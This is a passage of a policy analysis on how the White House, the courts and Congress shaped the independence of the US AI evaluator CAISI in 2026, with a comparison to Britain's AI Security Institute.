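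Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a "war of influence" among people close to the President, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Wiles didn't deal with AI policy day to day, but she had been receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model, and CAISI seems to have tested it a few days before the shutdown, but neither appears to have had much effect.

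CAISI did take part in the negotiations that followed. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to find a way to reopen access. On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

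The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger was serious enough to justify the shutdown. The administration blamed Anthropic's recklessness, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. By that account, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique allowed only routine defensive work and that several existing models could find the same software flaws. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described it as odd that the abilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

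A published assessment from CAISI could have narrowed this dispute considerably, but the public learned of CAISI's opinion from Anthropic. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it announced that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed the White House. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to report the most flattering part of what the testers told it, and readers can't check the claim against CAISI's results.

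An evaluator without legal powers shouldn't expect to make the final decision. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the decision-makers understood CAISI's evidence and rejected it, or barely considered it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He was glad the controls had ended but thought companies needed predictable rules.

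### An empty post and an unpublished framework

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, mentioned his departure alongside the dispute over Anthropic, but the timing alone doesn't show he left because of it. Named Commerce Department spokespeople confirmed the resignation and said Arvind Raman, NIST's director, would also run CAISI temporarily, according to Axios' *Scoop*. An unnamed official added that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department hadn't mentioned this in April, when its spokesman presented Fall as the next director and praised his scientific leadership.

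The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become head of NIST only three weeks before Fall resigned, and he has an agency much larger than the centre to run. An administration can weaken an evaluator by leaving such a post empty, without dismissing anyone or explaining itself. It may also have been hard to find a good candidate after what happened to Burns.

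In August the White House finished the voluntary framework for testing models that the June order required, but CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what the government looks for. But the White House could safely publish the procedures, including how long the government keeps a model, who sees the results and what part CAISI plays. Transformer had reported in July that CAISI's part would be "crucial", but without the framework there was no way to find out whether it was.

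### The Super Intelligence Force and a new line of command

On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on the technology. CAISI's latest name also includes the new term.

The Super Intelligence Force's leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They answer to the President and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of them runs the Commerce Department or NIST. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*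 (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority, so it is legally as fragile as CAISI. But it has much better access to the President, which matters more than its legal status for as long as he is interested.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration treats model safety as a matter of national security. He fears this will push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place in the group is some evidence against this, since his agency enforces consumer protection law.

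The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, which CNA relayed on 12 October, would put them under Kratsios and Cairncross. Around April, the month Burns lost his job and well before the June order, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. If so, the White House's role in running CAISI began with an invitation from the department, not a takeover. Both claims come from unnamed officials who spoke to one news site, The Information.

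An informal reporting line, like the one that became known in November, is harder for Congress to examine than a formal transfer, because there may be no order to request and no official who has to defend the arrangement at a hearing.

It can also change without notice. Cairncross lost his own job in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A person familiar with the decision said that Trump had supported firing him because he lacked the credentials. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had run cybersecurity at large companies and was the Pentagon's chief information officer, so she may well be a better judge of technical evidence. But for months, the official with the most direct control over what CAISI published was someone the White House, by this account, later considered unqualified.

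The task force has meanwhile worked on other ways of learning about dangerous models. On 12 November it discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December it met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump and set dates for their internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked in the Associated Press article what government testing is for if companies check themselves or hire someone to do it. The dates the White House announced in December cover only the companies' own checks, so they don't resolve his question.

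### Interference, or a seat closer to power?

The evidence is better for some of these events than for others.

| 2026 | Event | Point of control | Who used it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Burns loses the director's job | Appointment and removal | White House, or Commerce by its own account | Unnamed sources; department's statement |
| May | Page on three agreements disappears | Publication | White House, reportedly | Reuters' check of the site; unnamed sources for the instruction |
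| June | Security agencies get the lead on cyber tests | Choice of work; access to models | President | Published order |
| June | Public reports stop | Publication | Cairncross and others, reportedly | Unnamed sources |
| June | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Access to models, for users | Commerce Secretary | Letters that reporters saw |
| July | Fall resigns and the post stays vacant | Appointment | Fall; then Commerce | Named spokespeople |
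| August–September | Testing framework stays private | Publication | White House | CBS News report |
| October | Plan to move three officials | Choice of work | White House | Unnamed officials |
| November | Staff report informally to the White House | Choice of work | White House | Two unnamed former officials |

The critics fear that officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, but the evidence for this is uneven. None of the published accounts describes an official changing a test result. Muting is much better supported, because the reports did stop. The claim that officials act to please the industry has the weakest support. Companies and their allies disagreed with each other, as OpenAI and Sacks did over CAISI, and the administration forced a large American developer to withdraw its best products for more than two weeks. The dispute with Anthropic suggests a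 different danger, that officials will treat companies according to how well they get on with the President.

The argument for bringing CAISI closer to the White House is that good tests are useless if nobody with power reads them. The events of June support this. CAISI had tested Fable 5, but people with better access to the President decided what to do about it. If CAISI's officials had worked near Wiles, they might have persuaded her that the jailbreak was minor, or helped explain why it wasn't. Some people also told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

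By November there was little sign of these benefits. CAISI's regular budget hadn't grown and it had no permanent director. Three officials could also gain influence at the White House while the office they left lost its most senior people.

The case for moving officials closer to the President does not justify silencing their office. Until June 2026, CAISI both advised the government and published its assessments.

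## What independence can US law still protect?

Congress can still give CAISI legal duties, steadier funding and deadlines for publishing its reports. But it probably can no longer require a president to have cause for dismissing the head of an agency that writes or enforces rules. The Supreme Court took that power away on 29 June 2026, a few weeks after officials reportedly halted CAISI's reports. This requirement had been the main legal way to make a US agency independent. An independent evaluator would now have to rely on other legal provisions, most of which protect an agency's work better than its people.

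### The rule from 1935, and why the Court dropped it

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt's letter gave no such reason. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary and won. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court reasoned that the FTC exercised no part of the president's executive power, because it helped Congress by conducting investigations and the courts by advising judges on remedies in antitrust cases. Congress later created dozens of agencies whose leaders a president could dismiss only for cause.

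President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. The president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and in Roberts's view, a president can answer to voters for what those subordinates do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also relied on the first Congress, which treated removal as the president's own power in 1789, and on a 1926 case about a postmaster, in which the Court confirmed that power.

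The majority called the 1935 description of the FTC "almost fictional". Today the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies, under about 80 statutes. The Court's later decisions had treated all these powers as executive. Roberts added that freeing an agency from the president doesn't free it from politics, because it often becomes more dependent on Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the House in 1789 debated whether the president could remove officials at all, not whether Congress could set conditions on removal. In her view, stability and impartial administration are constitutional values alongside accountability, and presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC because they picked its chair and shaped its budget, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. Her most practical objection was that Congress had spent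 90 years giving powers to such agencies on the understanding that the president wouldn't control them.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but shared this last worry. The agencies keep their powers, and the president now directs how they use them. Congress can take the powers back only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

His point applies to proposals for an AI evaluator that could block the release of a model. Suppose Congress created one and protected its head from dismissal. When the Court has found such protections unconstitutional, it has struck them out and left the rest of the statute in force. If it did the same here, the president would control the releases of every frontier developer, which Congress never intended. Congress could guard against this by providing that the power to block releases lapses if a court strikes down the protection.

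Roberts's argument about accountability is strongest when the public can see what an agency did. If a president fires the person who wrote an unwelcome test report and then keeps the report secret, the power to fire that person hasn't made the president more accountable.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, by five votes to four, the Court protected the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that Congress may bar the president from dismissing governors without cause, and that he must give them notice and a chance to respond, though a written response may be enough. Judges may also keep a governor in office while a lawsuit continues.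 According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court held that "cause" has to imply unfitness for the post, and that wanting a "more congenial" replacement isn't enough. The Court didn't decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to dismiss Cook.

The Federal Reserve won because the majority thought it followed in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Those banks, which date from the country's early decades, influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between this ruling and *Slaughter*.

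The Congressional Research Service suggests that when bodies other than the Federal Reserve claim protection from political control, courts will look for similar institutions from the founding era. An office that tests software has no obvious founding-era counterpart, even though the practical case for keeping politicians away from its test results resembles the case for keeping them away from interest rates.

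### Is testing an AI model an executive act?

*Slaughter* leaves room for a body that only gathers and reports facts. Roberts wrote that some offices carry no executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which said that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might count as helping Congress. He also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, as long as it doesn't "foist" them on the president.

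CAISI resembles such a body in that it has no mandate against anyone. According to the majority, an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. CAISI tests American models because their developers agree to it, and no developer has to act on the results.

But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and works mainly for the executive, whereas the 1935 decision was about bodies with "no place in the executive department". The majority also counted investigation, along with prosecution, among the "quintessentially executive" powers. Its two remarks about investigation are compatible if the purpose is what matters, so that investigating a company to punish it is executive but investigating a subject to inform Congress is not. The dissenters weren't confident that this distinction would protect any agency. They listed the Chemical Safety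 Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the commissions likely to become purely executive.

A statute that gave an evaluator more power over companies would also make the evaluator easier for a president to control. If the law required developers to hand over their models, or let the evaluator fine them, the evaluator would be enforcing the law against private parties, and the president could almost certainly fire its head at will. Congress could avoid part of this conflict by having one body test models and report to Congress, while a regulator under the president decided what to do. The president could still ignore the evidence, but he would have more trouble keeping it from legislators who could criticise him for ignoring it.

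CAISI's director might have a separate defence against dismissal. *Slaughter* was about people at the top of an agency, while the director works under the head of NIST, who works under the Commerce Secretary. He is probably either an ordinary employee or an "inferior officer", the constitutional term for an officer who reports to someone below the president. Older cases let Congress restrict the dismissal of inferior officers who have limited duties and make no policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats the future of those cases as an open question. It also leaves open whether a president may personally dismiss an official whom a department head appointed.

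A law allowing CAISI's director to be removed only for cause could survive a court challenge, particularly if the job were confined to testing. Even then, it would offer little protection, because the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will and could press the Secretary to find a cause for removing the director.

### Protection for the people who run the tests

Below the top posts, the US government has long relied on the competitive civil service, which hires on merit through open competition. Most of its members can appeal a dismissal. But the law makes an exception for posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character", and the Trump administration has used it to create a category of career posts called Schedule Policy/Career.

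The Office of Personnel Management (2026) issued the final rule in February, effective 9 March. Agencies must still fill these posts on a nonpartisan basis, but can dismiss the people in them at will, without the usual procedures or appeals. The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026) puts the number affected at about 50,000, or 2% of the federal workforce.

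The personnel office mainly argues that supervisors find it very hard to remove people for misconduct or poor work. This is a serious problem for an evaluator in a fast-moving field, where an incompetent tester can miss a dangerous flaw. But the rule is also meant for employees who intentionally subvert presidential directives. A CAISI manager might refuse an order to leave a failed test out of a report because she thinks she is protecting the science, while her superiors think she is subverting a directive. Under the new rule, her superiors' view would prevail. The rule does tell agencies to write policies against prohibited personnel practices, but each agency would apply its own policy to its own managers.

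The rule keeps merit selection for hiring but introduces political control afterwards. Someone who chooses which models to test or negotiates with developers might hold a policy post, but an engineer who only runs tests doesn't obviously hold one. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) sets out how notice and appeal rights differ for people in the new category. The President decides by executive order which posts go into it. That decision is harder to challenge because the law people normally use to contest agency decisions doesn't treat the President as an agency. The steps agencies take to carry out his orders are probably easier to contest, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

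Lawsuits began before the rule was final, and judges in Washington and Maryland paused them until it came out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Rule Over Federal Worker Firings Exhumes Lawsuits* (2026). A coalition of unions renewed its challenge in March. In another case, Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June for a whistleblower group and an association of federal employees, argues that the scheme would take away employment protections that Congress required. It also challenges a further executive order from 3 June. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* still listed that case as ongoing in late July. For now, a CAISI employee can't be sure that a court would protect her if the President moved her post into the new category.

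*Slaughter* adds to the uncertainty. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for the civil service. Sotomayor pointed out that the government's own lawyer hadn't denied that his argument might extend to career civil servants. The Court didn't rule on civil service protections, and its older decisions in favour of them still stand. But a future administration could quote against them the majority's account of a "chain of dependence" from the president down to the "lowest officers".

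### What the two bills would change

The House science committee passed the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) in June. The bill would give CAISI a legal basis for the work it already does, which in theory includes coordinating other agencies on AI risks. Transformer expects that the stability of a legal basis would also help CAISI recruit.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's regular budget but only a third more than the $15 million it had in 2026, including a loan. Some lawmakers wanted far more, but a House rule kept them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

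The bill calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency there. Some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. Energy has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. Leaving Commerce could reduce one conflict of interest, though the Department of War would bring another, since it buys AI models. None of these moves would make CAISI more independent of the president, who can dismiss the head of each department.

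The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it inside the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

Licensing would give CAISI real authority for the first time. It would also weaken any claim that CAISI only reports facts, because CAISI would decide which private companies may work as auditors. Congress might reasonably accept that drawback, since an evaluator with $100 million, skilled staff and a legal role could be more useful than a poorly funded one whose director is slightly harder to dismiss.

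By mid-July nobody had formally introduced the draft. Most Democrats thought its clause overriding state AI laws went too far, and its sponsors were trying to pass other parts separately. Transformer suggested lawmakers might take up the licensing section after the November elections. That would leave them little time, because any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

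A list of tasks or a bigger budget would not address most of what happened to CAISI in 2026. Codifying CAISI would protect it from abolition, but the White House got most of what it wanted without abolishing it.

### Which clauses would have helped in 2026?

Collin Burns, who lost the director's job after four days in April, would have been hard to protect. If the Commerce Department's account is right, he hadn't fully started, so even a valid for-cause clause might not have covered him. A law requiring technical expertise wouldn't have kept him in the post, since his replacement was also qualified. A strict ban on people who had recently worked for a frontier developer would have excluded him. Qualification rules are more useful for stopping a president from replacing a scientist with a loyalist.

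A president can avoid qualification rules by leaving the post vacant. Congress could designate a senior career scientist at CAISI to take over automatically when that happens. It could also make the director subject to Senate confirmation, which might lead presidents to choose candidates more carefully. But the National Science Foundation's director also needs Senate confirmation, and acting heads have run the agency since April 2025.

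A duty to publish would have made the biggest difference in June, because officials would have struggled to justify halting every report, even with an exception for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for how agencies carry out their work, so a publication deadline would probably survive *Slaughter*.

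A president could still classify the results or prevent tests from being officially finished. Congress could make this harder by requiring CAISI to list each model publicly when testing begins and by counting the reporting deadline from that day. Outsiders would then know if a report was missing. Some tests would have to stay off the list because merely revealing that they exist could warn a foreign government, so the president could still evade the requirement in some cases. He could also dismiss a director who insisted on publishing.

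A duty to report to Congress would cover the results that are too sensitive to publish. CAISI would send them to a few committees, with secret details in a separate annex. The White House might insist on approving each report first, so the law should let the director send it directly. A president's lawyers could object that this interferes with his control over a subordinate, and *Slaughter* has strengthened that objection. The duty also depends on legislators willing to enforce it. The members of Congress who asked about the missing reports would have had a stronger complaint if CAISI had missed a legal deadline, but they would still have needed to hold up money or nominations to get an answer.

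The removal in May of a web page about three testing agreements would have been the easiest event to prevent. Congress could require CAISI to post every agreement within a few days and keep it online. This would raise few security objections, since the department had already announced these agreements. But the government could avoid the requirement by having another agency, such as the National Security Agency, sign the next agreement, so it should apply whenever a federal agency agrees to test a frontier model, with secret annexes where necessary.

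**A redirected reporting line.** Congress could name CAISI's director as the only person who chooses its tests and limit how long other offices may borrow its staff. But Congress would have difficulty stopping the president's aides from asking executive employees to report to them informally, as CAISI's staff were reportedly doing by November. *Slaughter* describes executive officials as the president's assistants, and a court that accepts this description is unlikely to let Congress forbid him to talk to them. Requiring a written log of outside instructions about tests and reports is more promising, but officials could evade it by phoning, and staff who can be fired at will would have little reason to record the calls.

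Congress itself kept CAISI's regular budget flat, so a clause restricting the president would not have prevented that. Multi-year funding would help protect CAISI against last-minute requests to cancel expiring funds, like the one the White House made in September 2026. If CAISI had three years to spend each appropriation, the money would be exposed to such a request in only one September out of three. The executive could still freeze hiring, which would prevent CAISI from using the money to hire staff.

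### Would another home be safer?

The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. The president can't dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, who serves for 15 years. *Slaughter* explicitly accepts agencies that assist Congress. An AI evaluator with the same status as the GAO would have been safe from four of the five events, though the evaluator's budget would still depend on legislators.

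This protection has serious drawbacks. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the evaluator couldn't regulate anyone. It also wouldn't have the same access to intelligence about foreign hackers as an agency the president controls. A president could tell other agencies not to cooperate with it, and developers who want his goodwill might prefer to give their models to an agency he controls. He also nominates the Comptroller General, though the Senate must confirm the nominee. Roberts's warning applies directly, because a party that controlled both chambers could pressure the evaluator itself.

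Placing a body in the legislative branch might not even deter a president from trying to remove its officials. Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress, is challenging her removal in court. The Supreme Court has let her stay in office during the case but hasn't ruled on whether the removal was lawful.

A federally funded research centre is a private organisation that does long-term work for a government sponsor. MIT, for example, runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon. The staff aren't federal employees, so the White House can't dismiss them or put their posts in Schedule Policy/Career, and the centre can often pay more than the civil service. This would have made it harder to force out Burns or to borrow his colleagues. But the sponsor approves and funds the work, and a president could order the sponsor to change the tasks or let the agreement expire.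 The centre could publish an unwelcome result only if its contract allowed this, and the government could insist on different terms at the next renewal.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other accidents, then recommends changes it can't impose. It is the closest American model for an evaluator that informs without regulating. A board of several members, with seats for both parties, can also make it harder for one person to suppress a finding. After *Slaughter*, though, a president may be able to dismiss the members from the other party. The Safety Board also has a quorum rule, so it can't act when too few members are in office. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums among the ways Congress could limit presidential influence, since the Senate can stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members. But a president who wanted no reports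 from an evaluator could dismiss enough members to make publishing them impossible. The law should let the evaluator's staff publish completed tests without a vote.

The Safety Board also has an advantage that no statute can copy, which is that everyone knows there should be a report after a plane crash. Hardly anyone outside the evaluator and the developer knows when an unreleased model has failed a test, so the public doesn't know to expect a report.

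| Home for the evaluator | Can the president remove its head? | Can he stop a report? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, with a duty to publish | Probably, through the Secretary if not directly | Only by delaying or classifying it, or by breaking the law | Daily exposure to the White House |
| Board like the National Transportation Safety Board | Probably, but unsettled if it only investigates | Perhaps, by leaving it without a quorum | Slower decisions |
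| Federally funded research centre | Not directly, but he can press the sponsor | Yes, unless the contract protects publication | Dependence on one sponsor |
| Office that serves Congress | No | No, but he can withhold information | No power over developers and less access to secrets |

The most practical arrangement would probably combine the first and last of these options. CAISI would stay in the executive branch, where it can work with the intelligence agencies, but would have to send its full results to a small technical team at the Government Accountability Office. That team would check CAISI's methods and tell Congress if a report was late or left out a result. It wouldn't need its own agreements with developers. A president could refuse to hand over the most secret material, but Congress would know about the refusal.

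Any such law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and few presidents want to give up control. Congress could make a signature more likely by delaying the strictest clauses until after the next presidential election. A president near the end of his term would then be limiting his successor, who might well come from the other party.

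## How do the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments place their evaluators?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statutory basis and no legal right to see a model, but it has several times CAISI's budget and the Prime Minister's attention. The EU AI Office can order a developer to open its model for testing and fine it for refusing. But it is part of the European Commission, whose political leaders also negotiate trade with the United States, home to most frontier developers. Neither evaluator has much formal independence. AISI has nevertheless kept publishing, while CAISI stopped, although their legal positions are much the same.

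### A British institute without a statute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government had spent four months building. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, and its external advisers stayed on when it became a permanent institute in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers didn't need an Act of Parliament to create the institute, so they can also move, shrink or close it without one.

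Andy Burnham moved AISI in July 2026. On his first day as Prime Minister, he abolished the science and technology department that had housed it, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned publicly that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, but he had no power to stop the change. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake".

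AISI's staff have more legal protection than AISI does. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after open competition, with some exceptions, and ordinary employment law limits dismissals. Under the Civil Service Code, officials must not ignore inconvenient facts when they advise ministers, or frustrate a policy once ministers have decided on it. A tester at AISI could therefore refuse to change a result, but she would have no right to publish it.

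The institute's leaders have close ties to Downing Street and the intelligence services. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. The current director, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI while he was Prime Minister. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's laboratory. These ties give its testers knowledge that an outside body would struggle to get. They also give agencies that want to keep a software flaw secret more chances to object before AISI publishes.

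### Is the British budget six or eight times the American one?

The British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

Published comparisons of AISI's funding with CAISI's differ mainly in whether they count CAISI's loan. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press put CAISI's at about one-eighth of AISI's. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120 million as $161 million, and at that rate AISI's £66 million is about $89 million. That is 5.9 times CAISI's 2026 funding of about $15 million with the loan, or 8.9 times the $10 million without it. The Associated Press's fraction implies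 a British budget nearer $80 million, so it may have used a different estimate or exchange rate.

The lower ratio better reflects what the two bodies could spend in 2026, while the higher one better reflects the regular funding their governments have given them. Neither includes the additional £120 million that Britain promised AISI in October. If AISI spent that money evenly over three years, its budget would rise to about £106 million a year, or nine and a half times CAISI's $15 million.

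The industry also wanted this increase. In *Budget Bytes*, the trade association techUK counted the money as a win because it had asked for the increase before the budget. A well-funded AISI suits companies that want competent tests but no regulator, and ministers who want influence abroad. Their support makes a sudden cut less likely, but it would give AISI little protection if it began to say things that neither group wanted to hear.

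### The minister who changed the scope

The clearest case of political control over AISI came in February 2025. At its launch, the institute was supposed to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and share a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

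Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth agreed, saying its focus had always been on security. UKAuthority's *ai safety institute becomes ai security institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, saw a pivot from safety to national security. Both sides may be right. A team that already spent most of its time on weapons and hacking could carry on as before, but the announcement made it harder for AISI staff to begin a large study of, say, whether a model treats patients of different races equally.

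A few days before the renaming, Vice President J.D. Vance had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in Paris, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign a declaration on inclusive AI. The timing gave reason to suspect that Britain was following Washington, which the British government denied, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

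Besides controlling the list of topics, Kyle wrote in a 2025 letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. The instruction was sensible, and critics could respond because he gave it openly. By contrast, the public learned of the White House's reported instructions to CAISI only from leaks.

Kyle's department also had a partnership with a company whose models AISI was testing. The press release that announced AISI's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Nothing suggests that the agreement affected a test, but AISI answered to the minister who had just promoted it.

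### The promise of arm's length

The government had earlier promised AISI more independence. In January 2025 it told a Commons committee that it would place the institute on a statutory footing and soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Kyle had told technology executives that the planned bill would turn AISI into an "arm's length government body", eWeek reported. In Britain, such a body usually has its own management, and ministers set its framework and budget but don't direct its daily work.

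By September 2026, researchers and lawmakers at an event in Parliament were still asking for AISI to have a statutory footing (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Burnham had by then moved AISI closer to the Prime Minister instead. One likely reason for the delay is that the government had tied AISI's future to a much more contentious plan to regulate developers. A short bill covering only AISI's tasks, director and publications would have met less resistance from companies, although ministers would still have had to give up some control.

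Two parliamentary committees have since asked for more than a statute for AISI. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single, independent regulator with the power to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee pointed out that developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that no regulator can test a system before its release or block it. It has members from both Houses and several parties, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

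The Commons business and science committee followed with its own proposal in November. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes how the committee would divide the work. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits and could pause training or prohibit a release. This would spare AISI the lawsuits and lobbying that enforcement attracts.

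A regulator that could ban products based on AISI's tests would also make AISI's independence more important, because companies would have far more reason to lobby the ministers who control AISI. A bill that created the regulator but left AISI inside the Cabinet Office would protect the regulator's decisions from political pressure better than it would protect the tests behind them.

Opponents object mainly to the single regulator. *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary for business clients, warns that one body might not know enough about fields as different as healthcare and law (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026). In a House of Lords debate in June, a peer who had served in the Conservative government also preferred to leave AI to existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

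The UK government has been cautious about new AI laws. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.

### Why has AISI kept publishing?

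AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. Security experts cited them widely, according to The Indian Express. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models list several flaws that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI doesn't publish everything, and outsiders can't tell how much it holds back, but nobody has reported anything in Britain like the general halt at CAISI.

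The best explanation is that British ministers gain from publication. Google DeepMind, the only major developer based in Britain, belongs to an American company, so a bad result about an American model does ministers little political harm at home. Publishing it also shows other governments that Britain has useful expertise. Burnham has based much of his AI diplomacy on AISI, offering its services to other countries and making AI safety a priority for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

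AISI also benefits from support in both main parties. A Conservative government founded it, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. In the Lords debate, the Conservative peer singled it out as something Britain was doing well. De Zoete, who runs it under Labour, worked for a Conservative prime minister. By contrast, CAISI began as President Biden's project, and his opponent inherited it. The theory that politicians insulate an agency because they expect to lose power doesn't fit AISI well, since neither party has yet wanted to use it against the other.

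AISI's narrower scope has probably made it easier to publish. Political parties rarely disagree over reports on bioweapons and hacking, but they might quickly disagree over a report on political bias in chatbots. Ministers have less reason to interfere with AISI's work when they have already excluded the most divisive subjects. AISI's apparent freedom to publish therefore depends partly on an earlier political decision about what it would study.

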